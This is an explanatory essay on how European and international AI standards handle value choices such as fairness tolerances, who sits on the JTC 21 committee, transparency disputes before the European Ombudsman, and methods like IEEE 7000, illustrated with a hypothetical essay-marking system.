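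One question of value is which measure of a system's performance should stay stable. For a filter that selects videos for children, Tamponi and colleagues would put precision first, because blocking some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop that uses software to detect shoplifters may accept false alarms to catch most thieves, but the customers it wrongly stops would probably prefer fewer false alarms.

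Somebody also has to decide which changes the system must withstand. A self-driving car needs protection against people who deliberately tamper with its input, but a model that forecasts the spread of a virus may not. Software that reads medical scans may have to cope with different scanners, radiation doses and patient sizes. A provider cannot maximise everything, because some design choices make a model more accurate on ordinary data but easier to attack. Finally, somebody has to decide how large a drop in performance is tolerable.

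Suppose software marks history essays and agrees with human examiners on 95% of essays without spelling mistakes. A standard allows this figure to fall by at most two percentage points when essays contain spelling mistakes. Of 1,000 candidates, 100 have dyslexia, and the software agrees with the examiners on only 80% of their essays. It still agrees on 95% of the essays by the other 900.

Overall agreement is then 93.5%, so the software passes. But its marks differ from the examiners' for 20 of the 100 candidates with dyslexia, compared with 5 in every 100 of the others. If the limit applied to each group separately, the software would fail by a wide margin. Both versions of the standard are precise, and the committee decides how much protection disabled candidates get when it chooses between them. If it requires only that performance remain "appropriate", the company can choose to measure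 performance by the overall average.

The committee also needs to know the purpose of the exam. Every spelling mistake should change the mark in a spelling test, but the same mistakes are irrelevant in an exam that doesn't measure spelling.

By late 2025, the EU had adopted only one international document on robustness, a technical report on neural networks. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the report surveys assessment methods and defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No system can literally meet that definition, so each provider has to choose the circumstances in which its system should maintain performance.

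Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system. General standards would define shared terms and principles, and standards for particular fields would identify risks and match them to tests. Providers could also add new methods to a shared collection of benchmarks and good practice. Teachers could then help write a standard for exam software that mentions dyslexia. The committee would still have to decide how large a gap to allow, but only for one use, which its members would understand. But Europe would need many more committees, and the existing one has already missed its deadlines.

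Committees have so far tended to write vague standards. For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) analysed 436 ethics charters for AI and interviewed experts from JTC 21. The Act grew partly out of such charters, and standards were supposed to turn the charters' principles into requirements that companies could apply. Gornet found that standards bodies were avoiding difficult choices by keeping their texts general, so the standards "loop back to ethics charters" and repeat their content. Gornet warned that JTC 21's planned framework on trustworthiness might largely restate existing ethical and legal requirements.

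Gornet last updated the thesis in March 2025, a year before the committee circulated its working draft on bias. That draft specifies the steps a provider must take much more exactly than a charter does, but it still lets the provider choose the metric and the tolerance. Gornet's criticism therefore still applies to the choices of value, though less to the procedures. Precise standards are difficult to write for non-physical harms such as discrimination (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), which is a reason to expect this pattern to last. The Ada Lovelace Institute similarly expects neither the Act nor its standards to answer the legal and political questions the requirements raise.

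Vague standards can also mislead the public. A high-risk system that passes its conformity assessment carries the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU rules. Gornet and Maxwell cite research showing that people often take the mark for a guarantee of quality or safety, even though a product can carry it without approval from a public authority. Breast implants and glucose monitors with serious defects have carried it. A parent who saw the mark on the essay software might wrongly assume that someone other than the company had decided what counts as fair marking.

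### Should committees answer the hard questions themselves?

Laux and colleagues describe three pathways for the committees. The first is to answer the hard questions directly. To do this legitimately, a committee would have to consult widely, work openly and produce standards that respond to the interests of everyone affected. JTC 21, with its industry-heavy membership and confidential drafts, falls well short of this.

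A mixed committee might not agree on questions of value. In 2018 the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts, about half of them from industry and the rest from universities and civil society. The group worked on ethics guidelines for nine months but could not agree on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that should never be allowed. It published a list of "critical concerns" instead. This is reasonable evidence that a mixed committee will struggle with questions about AI in general, but weaker evidence about narrow questions, such as how accurately software should mark the essays of dyslexic pupils.

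A single definition of fairness for all high-risk AI could also be wrong even if everyone agreed to it, because it would ignore differences between fields. Orwat and colleagues point out that societies have come to apply different ideas of equality in different areas. For example, equality of opportunity matters most in work and education, and equality of political status matters most in elections.

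### Can they borrow a consensus?

The second pathway is for committees to look for answers in laws and treaties. This has a better claim to legitimacy, because parliaments and governments wrote those texts. Laux and colleagues say standards bodies usually take this approach, and their main example is ISO's work on social responsibility.

ISO's consumer policy committee recommended a social responsibility standard that auditors could use for certification. A second advisory group, which included labour, environmental groups and developing countries, objected that ISO had no authority to set social obligations and should avoid issues that only politics could resolve. The resulting document, ISO 26000, offers guidance, and ISO says that any certificate based on it would misrepresent its purpose.

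Even then, the drafters nearly reported a consensus that did not exist. They wanted to include the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for doing nothing. Governments disagreed about whether the principle should take account of costs. Some feared that their experts' behaviour in the drafting group could count as state practice and help create international law. The experts, who were formally independent, began to respond to their governments' positions, and the final text hardly went beyond principles that states already accepted.

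Laux and colleagues found similar caution in the AI documents of SC 42, the international committee. One report recommends that an AI system not do a task worse than a human, but does not specify whether "worse" refers to speed, accuracy or reliability. A guide for company boards recommends that AI "not exacerbate" the harm a customer suffers when a bank refuses a loan, but does not explain how to measure that harm. In a third document, the examples of how AI can affect human rights all concern civil and political rights, such as freedom of expression. Someone rejected by hiring software might care more about a social right, the right to work.

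ISO could avoid its problem by publishing guidance. CEN and CENELEC can't, because the Commission wants standards that companies can use to show compliance. If the two bodies find no consensus and word the standard to avoid the question, the decision passes to the developer and then to the person using the system. Laux and colleagues warn that this person may be blamed when something goes wrong, despite having little influence on the design. With the essay software, that would be the teacher who approved the marks.

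### Can disclosure put the choice in better hands?

Laux and colleagues prefer a third pathway, which they call "ethical disclosure by default". The standard would require every provider to run a minimum set of tests, document its choices in a common format and make the results available, so that people closer to the decision could judge them. It would not set an acceptable level of unfairness. The essay software company, for example, would have to report agreement with examiners separately for candidates with and without dyslexia, using the same method as its competitors.

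The idea comes partly from discrimination law, where judges decide case by case and rarely set general thresholds. Standard statistical evidence could make those decisions more consistent while leaving each ruling to the judge. Gornet and Maxwell also argue that a standard can define ways of measuring fairness, but should not choose which one suits a particular use or set the acceptable level.

Disclosure is more legitimate than the first pathway because the committee decides less, but the committee still has to choose which figures providers report, as Gornet and Maxwell's discussion of facial recognition tests shows. An average error rate can hide a poor result for one group, as it did with the essay software. The type of error also matters, because a false match can lead the police to accuse an innocent person, while a false non-match can shut someone out of a building. A company that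 could choose which rate to publish would probably publish the lower one.

This pathway is also more feasible, because committee members who disagree about the right threshold can still agree on what to report. Making the reports public is harder. Laux and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal goes beyond the Act's own reporting duties, and companies on the committee have little reason to accept more than the law requires. The bias profile in the European draft on bias goes to the authorities but not to the people affected.

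Even public reports help only if somebody acts on them. Laux and colleagues would give access to the organisations that use a system, the people affected, civil society groups, lawyers, courts and regulators. Their positions differ a great deal:

- **The exam board** can refuse to buy the software or have people mark some of the essays. It has the most power, but it may be buying the software to save money.
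- **Candidates with dyslexia** have the strongest motive to act, but they cannot choose the software. They would have to complain or sue, probably with help from a disability group.
- **Regulators** can order a correction if they have enough staff to read the reports.
- **Courts** can give a binding answer, but only after somebody brings a case.

Disclosure did little for applicants in New York, where few could find the bias audits and the published reports did not help anyone decide whether to apply. Laux and colleagues model their proposal on institutions such as hospitals and universities, which already have procedures for ethical dilemmas. But a research ethics committee can usually stop a study it considers unacceptable, and most people who would receive a report on an AI system have no such power. Disclosure would work better if the law also required the exam board to publish its reasons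 for accepting the reported gap, because candidates would then have a decision to challenge.

### The case for including rights in standards

Marion Ho-Dac, a law professor who volunteers on France's AI standards commission, argues that standards have to take rights into account. In *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023), written while the Act was still a draft, she points out that many of the dangers of high-risk AI are dangers to rights. A risk standard that left them out would omit much of what the law is for. She adds that private organisations are often the first to say standards bodies lack the competence to deal with rights, probably because these organisations want to avoid the subject.

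She replies to the critics that standards need only support rights. They can help a provider work out which rights its system affects, anticipate harm to them and reduce it. They do not have to weigh one right against another, because the law does that when it bans some uses of AI and allows others under conditions. Companies need to know in advance what to do, and courts can still judge the results.

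In data protection, there is a precedent for giving companies a standard method while letting regulators find that a company that followed it still broke the law. In 2022 European standards bodies adopted EN 17529, a standard on building privacy into products, but nobody expected the Commission to cite it as proof of compliance with data protection law. The French data protection authority treats a related ISO standard as the state of the art, though not as a certificate of compliance.

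The AI Act's standards differ because following them gives a provider a presumption of conformity. Ho-Dac is right that the provider's legal duty still applies, and that an authority can act against a provider who breaches it. But she says the binding rules are sufficient "in theory", and the practice may be less favourable. Gornet and Maxwell cite Advocate General Medina, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who saw no realistic alternative to harmonised standards for manufacturers. Departing from them would be too great a commercial risk. So most providers will probably follow the standards.

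There are political checks too. Member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard, although Gornet and Maxwell note that neither can veto one. The Commission, which answers to the Parliament, told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that it was involved in the AI standards "much more than usual". But the meetings are confidential, so the public can't tell which choices the officials influenced. Hennessy and Mügge add that too much interference could damage the standards bodies' legitimacy.

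Ho-Dac's distinction between supporting rights and balancing them depends on lawmakers having already done the balancing. They have done it for some uses, such as emotion recognition in offices. For high-risk systems, however, Article 9 requires only that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable". A standard that gives methods but no limits may fully respect the distinction and still leave the balancing to the provider.

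### What the EU Court has changed

In 2016, the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt*, a dispute between a builder and a supplier, that a harmonised standard is part of EU law because of its legal effects. It pointed to the Commission's control over the process, from requesting a standard to citing it in the Official Journal. The Court can therefore interpret a harmonised standard, so the committee that wrote it does not have the final word on its meaning. Ho-Dac adds that the EU courts can hear actions to annul a standard in connection with a formal objection.

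The ruling did not give the public a role in writing standards. If anything, it made the lack of one harder to defend, because it confirmed that private bodies draft texts that become part of the law. The ruling is also of limited use against a vague standard. If the standard only tells the provider to choose and justify a tolerance, a court can check that the provider did so, but would have no limit to enforce. It would have to interpret words in the Act, such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", case by case.

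The second ruling concerned public access to standards. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for the text of four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell the documents. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and found an overriding public interest in disclosure. It reasoned that people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law.

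By the same reasoning, a job applicant or a journalist now has a strong case for seeing EN 18286, the first standard cited under the AI Act. But the ruling did not abolish copyright in standards, and Gornet and Maxwell found it unclear whether the Commission must publish all harmonised standards or only release them on request. The ruling also did not cover non-harmonised standards or a provider's internal test results. With the essay software, a parent might be able to read the rule that lets a company set its own tolerance, but not find out what tolerance it chose.

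### Which objections apply to which standards

Every standard involves some value choices, because its committee has to decide what matters enough to include. How much those choices matter depends on what the standard specifies.

| What the standard fixes | Example | The value choice it contains |
|---|---|---|
| A format | How a system records its decisions | Which events are worth recording |
| A test method | How to measure errors by group | Which groups and errors count |
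| A duty to disclose | Who receives the test results | Who gets a chance to object |
| A limit on physical harm | The force a surgical robot may apply | How much safety is worth its cost |
| A limit on harm to a right | The largest permitted gap between groups | Whose disadvantage is acceptable |

The objection that committees lack a mandate applies to every row of the table, but it is weak against a format for logs. It is strongest against the last row, where people disagree about the harm itself and the answer depends on the reasons for causing it. The argument that product-safety methods do not carry over to rights also applies to the last row, but it is no reason to reject a limit on the force a surgical robot can exert.

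Other objections depend on how a standard is written and used. The objection that providers end up making the choice applies to standards that do not set a level, including those that require only disclosure. The objection about burden of proof applies to harmonised standards, but purely voluntary ISO documents do not shift the burden in favour of companies that follow them. Publication can address the objection about secrecy.

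Legislators can fix the lack of a mandate in the last row by answering some of the questions themselves. Making the text more precise would not fix it. For example, when legislators banned most emotion recognition at work, they did not need a technical committee to set an acceptable error rate for it.

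## Who writes AI standards, and which values get left out?

When legislators leave a question of value open, the people on the standards committee either answer it or pass it on to companies. The committee members' interests therefore matter, but the public can't easily find out what they are. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the members of JTC 21, the committee that writes the standards for the EU AI Act. A code of conduct also forbids participants in its confidential meetings from revealing who else attended or who those people work for.

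### Getting a seat on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes Camille Dornier in its investigation *Bias baked in*. Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, says an organisation that pays a membership fee to a national standards body can then ask to join its delegation. A company with branches in several EU countries can do this in each of them. Dornier calls this "a business-oriented model".

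A company with people in several delegations can make its view look like international agreement. In committee meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands and said much the same thing, and that they turned out to "have the same line manager". Sources also suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly.

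The fee is often a smaller obstacle than the time. JTC 21 has five working groups and holds plenary meetings around Europe, including a four-day meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11*, 2025). If each working group took three hours a week of calls and reading, a company could divide the work among five employees, but a charity with one specialist would have to find 15 hours a week or choose which drafts to ignore. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found similar obstacles for civil society groups in its interviews, including the time required and the difficulty of understanding the process from outside.

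The consensus rule makes attendance more valuable. In standards work, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, so it doesn't require a unanimous vote. Opposition is hard to sustain without attending meetings. If the charity's specialist objects to a clause in March and misses the meetings in April and May, the others may reasonably conclude, without breaking a rule or acting in bad faith, that the objection has lapsed.

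Early contributions matter too. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, explains that a draft often begins as a blank page and an open call for text. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it. Other members then spend their time amending that policy, and if most of it survives, the company that wrote it has little to change to comply. A disability group is unlikely to have a ready-made procedure for testing exam software that it could submit.

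The EU tries to reduce this imbalance by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work. According to the European Commission, their yearly grants average €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for the trade union confederation ETUC. These grants cover standards on every subject, from toys to building materials, so only part of the money goes to work on AI.

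The money has had some effect. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards convenes the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Other participants include the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. But ECOS seems mainly to monitor the work without joining the technical discussions, and the Commission acknowledges that the funded organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

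### Corporate Europe Observatory's count of 143 members

Corporate Europe Observatory had no official list of JTC 21 members, so it compiled its own for an investigation published in January 2025. Many members mention their work on LinkedIn and tag one another in posts. The group followed these posts and tags and found 143 people who said they were involved. The last row of the table covers everyone outside the four groups that the investigation counts.

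| Background | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the sample. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee, but a few multinationals had several. The group found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. Together, these five companies had at least 15 people in the sample, slightly more than all of civil society.

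The sample is evidence that large technology companies are well represented, but it can't establish their share of the committee because it includes only people who advertise their role. Consultants have a commercial reason to do that and civil servants may not, so the method could overstate the share of consultants. It could also miss company employees whose employers prefer discretion.

The uncertainty in this share also depends on the size of the whole committee. In January 2025 the Commission said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If the true number was 200, the sample of 143 missed 57 people, and the share from companies and consultancies could have been anywhere from 39% to 68%. According to more recent figures, the committee has over 1,000 experts. With 1,000 experts, the same sample would allow a share anywhere from 8% to 94%. These limits assume that either all or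 none of the missing experts come from companies and consultancies, which is unlikely, but a narrower estimate requires assuming that the people on LinkedIn resemble the rest.

A head count also gives every member equal weight, although some may write whole clauses and others may never speak. National bodies cast the formal votes, so ten employees of one company in a single delegation may have less influence than five spread across five countries.

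### Two official answers about who is in the majority

The European Commission had no official figures, but its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that "industry still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It added that civil society experts, especially in law and fundamental rights, were clearly more numerous than in other work on product safety.

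In February 2026 the Commission gave a different picture, citing a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group had launched in March 2025. According to the Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, and the Commission did not say in its reply how many experts responded. If experts with an interest in inclusiveness were more likely to answer, the questionnaire would overstate their share.

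The two counts may conflict less than they appear to, because a self-employed consultant could be a "consultancy" in the first and an "independent" in the second. Moving all 24 consultants out of the industry group in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would leave industry with 38% and everyone else with 62%. Who has the majority may therefore depend on whom the consultants work for, which members don't have to disclose.

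The Commission also argues that companies should have a prominent role because they have the technical expertise and will have to use the standards. This is a good reason to have many engineers on a committee that writes test methods, but a weaker reason to let their employers have the most influence over who should see the results. Knowing how to build hiring software does not qualify someone to speak for the applicants it rejects.

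### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. On 16 July 2025, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor or unlawful conduct by EU institutions (case 1974/2025/MIK). The Commission replied in August that the department responsible did not hold such documents.

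The complaint argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the Commission has to ensure that their development is open and accountable. It also alleged that a few large companies dominated the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for four changes:

- publication of the experts' affiliations
- a duty on consultants to declare their interests and name their clients
- publication of minutes and working documents
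- a better balance between business and the rest of society

The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of members and their employers. She noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it, which she found difficult to reconcile with case law that requires the Commission to monitor their work in detail.

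In its February 2026 reply, the Commission recognised that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting of a standard, but it rejected most of the requested changes. It said it could not provide a list of experts' employers because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also argued that the Court's ruling on free access to standards doesn't extend to drafts and minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

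The legal argument has some force, but under it the public gains a right to see the text only after the important choices have been made. Anyone can comment on a draft earlier, during the public enquiry, but commenters can't see which alternatives the experts rejected or whose proposal they adopted.

The Commission gave another reason for not copying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 required the same declaration, companies that sell AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose much of its expertise. This is a strong objection to banning conflicts of interest, but it doesn't apply to disclosing them, since a Microsoft engineer could name her employer and keep her seat. On disclosure, the Commission said only that the effect on the standards bodies' business model would need to be assessed.

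In the European Ombudsman's April 2026 *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho welcomed the Commission's cooperation but described transparency as an important open issue. She pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and lists of participants, a question the Commission had treated as settled. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

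Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. According to the decision summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of a standard before approving it, and was working to increase civil society participation. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

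The complaint had failed, but when the European Ombudsman announced the outcome two days later, the headline was her request for more transparency. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her jurisdiction. The case produced the most detailed public account so far of how the committee works, but no public list of the experts' employers.

A change in the law could go further. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). It aims to speed up the system and give smaller companies more representation (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). Smaller companies could weaken the hold of a few multinationals, but a small company that sells hiring software has much the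 same interest in a lenient standard as a large one. A faster process could help charities that can't afford years of meetings, or hurt them if they have to read the same drafts in half the time.

### Discrimination in the EU code of practice

A value can disappear from a standard without outsiders noticing, because they never see the committee's earlier drafts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is easier to study because its drafts are public. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote this voluntary code, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Companies that provide such models also had separate workshops with the drafters.

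Part of the code concerns the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of further risks for providers to consider. The final text, from July 2025, requires signatories to always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

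The code still requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination and privacy, when they look for other systemic risks. But each signatory decides whether a risk it finds is systemic. Suppose a company finds that its model writes weaker references for women than for men with the same record. If the model also gives useful advice on nerve agents, the company has to assess that danger under the code. But it could study the references, conclude that the problem isn't systemic, and have no further duties under this part of the code.

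The change can be defended on legal grounds. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Help with a nerve agent fits that description, because a weak model can't provide it. Weak models can discriminate too, so discrimination arguably belongs under other rules, such as equality law and the requirements for high-risk systems. But the Act's definition expressly mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and its recitals name harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to consider. A widely used model could also influence references at thousands of employers at once, which no single biased manager could do.

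The final text gave discrimination less weight than the first draft did. The drafts do not show why, but company lobbying and the legal definition are both possible explanations. The process had many participants, and civil society groups could join, read every draft and object in public. A large number of participants therefore does not guarantee that a concern will keep its weight in the final text.

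### The instruction to change NIST's framework

In the United States, the government asked for certain values to be removed. NIST developed its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework through 18 months of open consultation with more than 240 organisations. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

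The effect on the framework depends on how literally NIST applies the instruction. One category in the framework asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks, which makes it an obvious candidate for removal. The framework also says that a trustworthy system should be fair, "with harmful bias managed", and the plan did not list fairness or bias among the topics to remove. An employer could therefore still find a reason in the framework to test its hiring software for racial bias, but lose the advice to have people from different backgrounds review the results.

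A 2024 supplement on generative AI raises more difficult cases. Its list of risks includes environmental impacts and "information integrity", which covers the spread of false content. If NIST deleted the word "misinformation" but kept the test for false content, the change would mostly be one of vocabulary. If it removed the whole subject, companies would have no guidance on a harm that their models can cause.

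NIST continued to work on other subjects. In December 2025 it published a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, a priority of the Action Plan. The profile does not replace the 2023 framework.

The framework is voluntary, so a company can still manage any risk it likes, and American discrimination law applies whatever NIST publishes. But guidance affects what a risk manager can justify to a sceptical finance department. Defenders of the instruction can also point out that an elected government has a better mandate to choose values than a technical committee does. That is a fair reply to anyone who objects that standards bodies are unelected. But inclusive consultation could not keep these values in the text, and the next government could use the same mandate to restore the deleted subjects. Companies would then have to deal with a framework that changes with each election.

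### Does membership explain the gap?

The simplest explanation for weak AI standards is that companies write them to suit themselves, and some insiders partly support it. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. His statements, along with the accounts of coordinated comments and internal policies used as first drafts, are good evidence that companies try to influence the text and have the means to do so.

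It is weaker evidence that they succeed. The interviews involved just over ten people, several of them anonymous, and a campaign group chose which remarks to print. In the best-documented decision, JTC 21 chose to write its own standards on risk and quality management, against the preference Hallensleben describes. The Commission had insisted on the Act's definition of risk, which suggests that a clear instruction from outside the committee can matter more than who sits on it.

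Other explanations fit many of the same facts:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Company influence | Insiders describe coordinated comments and ready-made drafts | Why JTC 21 wrote its own standards where ISO texts were available |
| Technical difficulty | Fairness metrics conflict, whoever attends the meeting | Why people affected by a system can't see its test results, which are easy to publish |
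| Deadlines | CEN and CENELEC had to take exceptional measures to finish six late drafts | Why ISO documents without an EU deadline are also vague |
| Unclear law | The Act requires "acceptable" risk but sets no limit | Why committees seldom use their freedom to set stricter limits themselves |

These explanations can reinforce one another. When the law is unclear, a committee has more choices to make, and companies have more to gain from attending. When a deadline is close, the experts are more likely to accept a text that somebody has already written. Delay can also serve a company's interests. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to apply the rules for high-risk systems only once standards and other support were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. Under such a rule, prolonging the search for consensus would have postponed the law.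 The legislators later set fixed dates, which removed most of the incentive to delay. There is no public evidence that a company delayed the standards to postpone the law.

Researchers could separate these explanations if they knew who had proposed each change and what became of it. New York City published the comments on its hiring rule, so Groves and colleagues could compare what industry and civil society had asked for with the final text. This comparison doesn't prove influence, since the city may have had its own reasons for its decisions. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for JTC 21, because the comments and the commenters' employers are confidential.

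Publishing the comments would also reveal influence that a count of members misses. Suppose companies submit 300 comments on a draft, civil society groups submit 20, and the committee accepts half of each. The committee has treated both sides equally, but the companies have made 150 changes and the civil society groups ten. Giving civil society a few more seats would do little about this unless the people in them had time to write comments. A committee could compensate by inviting comments from the people its standard affects, such as rejected job applicants, and by recording why it turns down any of those comments.

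## What have standards bodies done about the gap?

Standards bodies and public authorities have responded to most of these criticisms. Some responses have changed a text or a procedure, while others are still promises. The table sorts the responses by the problem they address.

| Problem | Already changed | Only promised |
|---|---|---|
| Standards pay little attention to rights | The EU's rights agency now advises JTC 21 | ISO, IEC and ITU say they will develop standards with human rights in mind |
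| Engineers lack a way to turn values into requirements | Three optional methods exist | ISO, IEC and ITU say they will pay more attention to AI's effects on society |
| Affected groups struggle to take part | A JTC 21 task group runs workshops and surveys | A proposed EU law would strengthen the duty to include them |
| Standards arrive late | A small group finishes delayed drafts, and CEN and CENELEC can skip a final vote | The same proposal aims to cut the average drafting time from six years to four |
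| Voters have no control over the text | Commission officials follow the drafting closely | The proposal would clarify when the Commission can write specifications itself |

### Statements of principle

The United Nations human rights office's 2023 report *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* explains that a technical standard can protect people's rights or make it easier to violate them, and that cost, technical complexity and closed procedures keep many human rights experts out of the drafting. The office recommended that standards bodies open up their procedures, make their documents easier to obtain and consider human rights while they draft, but the bodies don't have to follow this advice.

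ISO, IEC and ITU made commitments of their own in the Seoul Statement, which they issued on 2 December 2025 at a summit in South Korea. According to ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), which reproduces the text, the three organisations promise to:

- take account of how AI interacts with people, organisations, the environment and society
- deepen their understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other
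- strengthen an inclusive community of people who develop and apply AI standards
- work with governments and companies on training and other "capacity building"

The promise on human rights is a notable step for ISO, because one of its advisory groups had objected during the preparation of its guidance on social responsibility that ISO had no authority to set social obligations. But the wording is cautious. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) describes a vision of AI systems that "uphold fundamental rights", while the statement only says that standards should be developed "considering human rights". A committee could keep that promise by considering the rights of job applicants, even if it then left them out of the standard as too controversial. The statement also sets no deadline and names no existing standard that needs revision.

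The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors, took part in the summit. GNI (2025) calls the statement "an important first step" but criticises existing standards. Some biometric standards, for example, have no safeguards against bias, and some AI standards refer to "applicable legal requirements" where GNI would prefer international human rights norms. In a country that allows employers to discriminate by sexual orientation, hiring software could meet every applicable legal requirement and still reject an applicant for being gay. GNI adds that standards often cover only a few rights, or replace them with vaguer words such as "ethics" and "trust".

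ISO has a practical reason for the vaguer wording, since its members are national standards bodies from 170 countries whose laws differ. A text that named specific rights might never get enough votes. GNI accepts that standards written this way may work in many jurisdictions, but objects that they don't give people in those places the same protection.

There is little evidence so far that the statement has changed any standards. In January 2026, the head of ITU's standards bureau reported on it to the agency's advisory group. His report describes the summit but proposes no new work. SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, has drafts on human oversight and on AI that nudges people's behaviour. These fit the statement's promise to consider social effects, but standards usually take years to write, so the committee probably started on them before the summit.

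The promise of inclusion is easier to check. In Europe, the four organisations that the EU funds to take part in standards work have a right to join the technical committees of CEN and CENELEC. In ISO and IEC, the national members of each committee decide case by case whether to admit such a group. Hennessy and Mügge quote a 2025 report by an EU advisory forum, which found that some ISO and IEC committees had rejected three of the four (ETUC, ECOS and Small Business Standards). If ISO and IEC gave such groups a right to join, they would be backing their stated principle of inclusion with a change in procedure.

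### From a value to a test: IEEE 7000

A committee that wants to protect a value also needs a way to turn that value into something engineers can build. In 2021 the engineers' association IEEE published a method for doing this, IEEE 7000, which ISO and IEC adopted the following year. The method applies to many kinds of technology, including AI.

The essay-marking software from the discussion of robustness can illustrate the steps. A company that followed IEEE 7000 would proceed roughly like this:

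1. **Describe the context.** The company works out how people will use the software and whom it will affect. That includes pupils, teachers and the exam board, but also universities that never see the software and rely on its marks.
2. **Collect values.** It asks these people, or others who can speak for them, about the benefits and harms they foresee, the effects on people's character, and the duties that the software might lead someone to neglect. These questions come from three traditions in moral philosophy: utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. A pupil with dyslexia might ask for fair marks, while a teacher might worry that pupils will learn to write for a machine.
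3. **Set priorities.** The company groups the values and ranks them, with the involvement of senior managers. Suppose fair marking comes first.
4. **Write ethical requirements.** One might be that spelling mistakes must not lower the mark in an exam that does not test spelling.
5. **Write system requirements.** Engineers turn this into something they can test. For example, the software's rate of agreement with human examiners may be at most three percentage points lower for candidates with dyslexia than for other candidates.

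The software in the earlier example has a gap of 15 points, so it would fail this test by 12 points. The company would also need enough essays by candidates with dyslexia, since a result based on 100 essays could be off by several points.

The main advantage of IEEE 7000 is that it makes the company record how it got from the value to the number. An inspector who sees a three-point limit can trace it back to the pupil's concern about fair marks and ask whether the limit addresses that concern. Under the standard, the designers of the American health-care software might have had to explain why they measured need by cost.

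The company still makes the important choices. It decides whom to ask, how to rank their answers and how large a gap to allow. It could listen carefully to pupils with dyslexia, then rank fast results above fair marks and accept a gap of ten points.

### Assessing the impact on people

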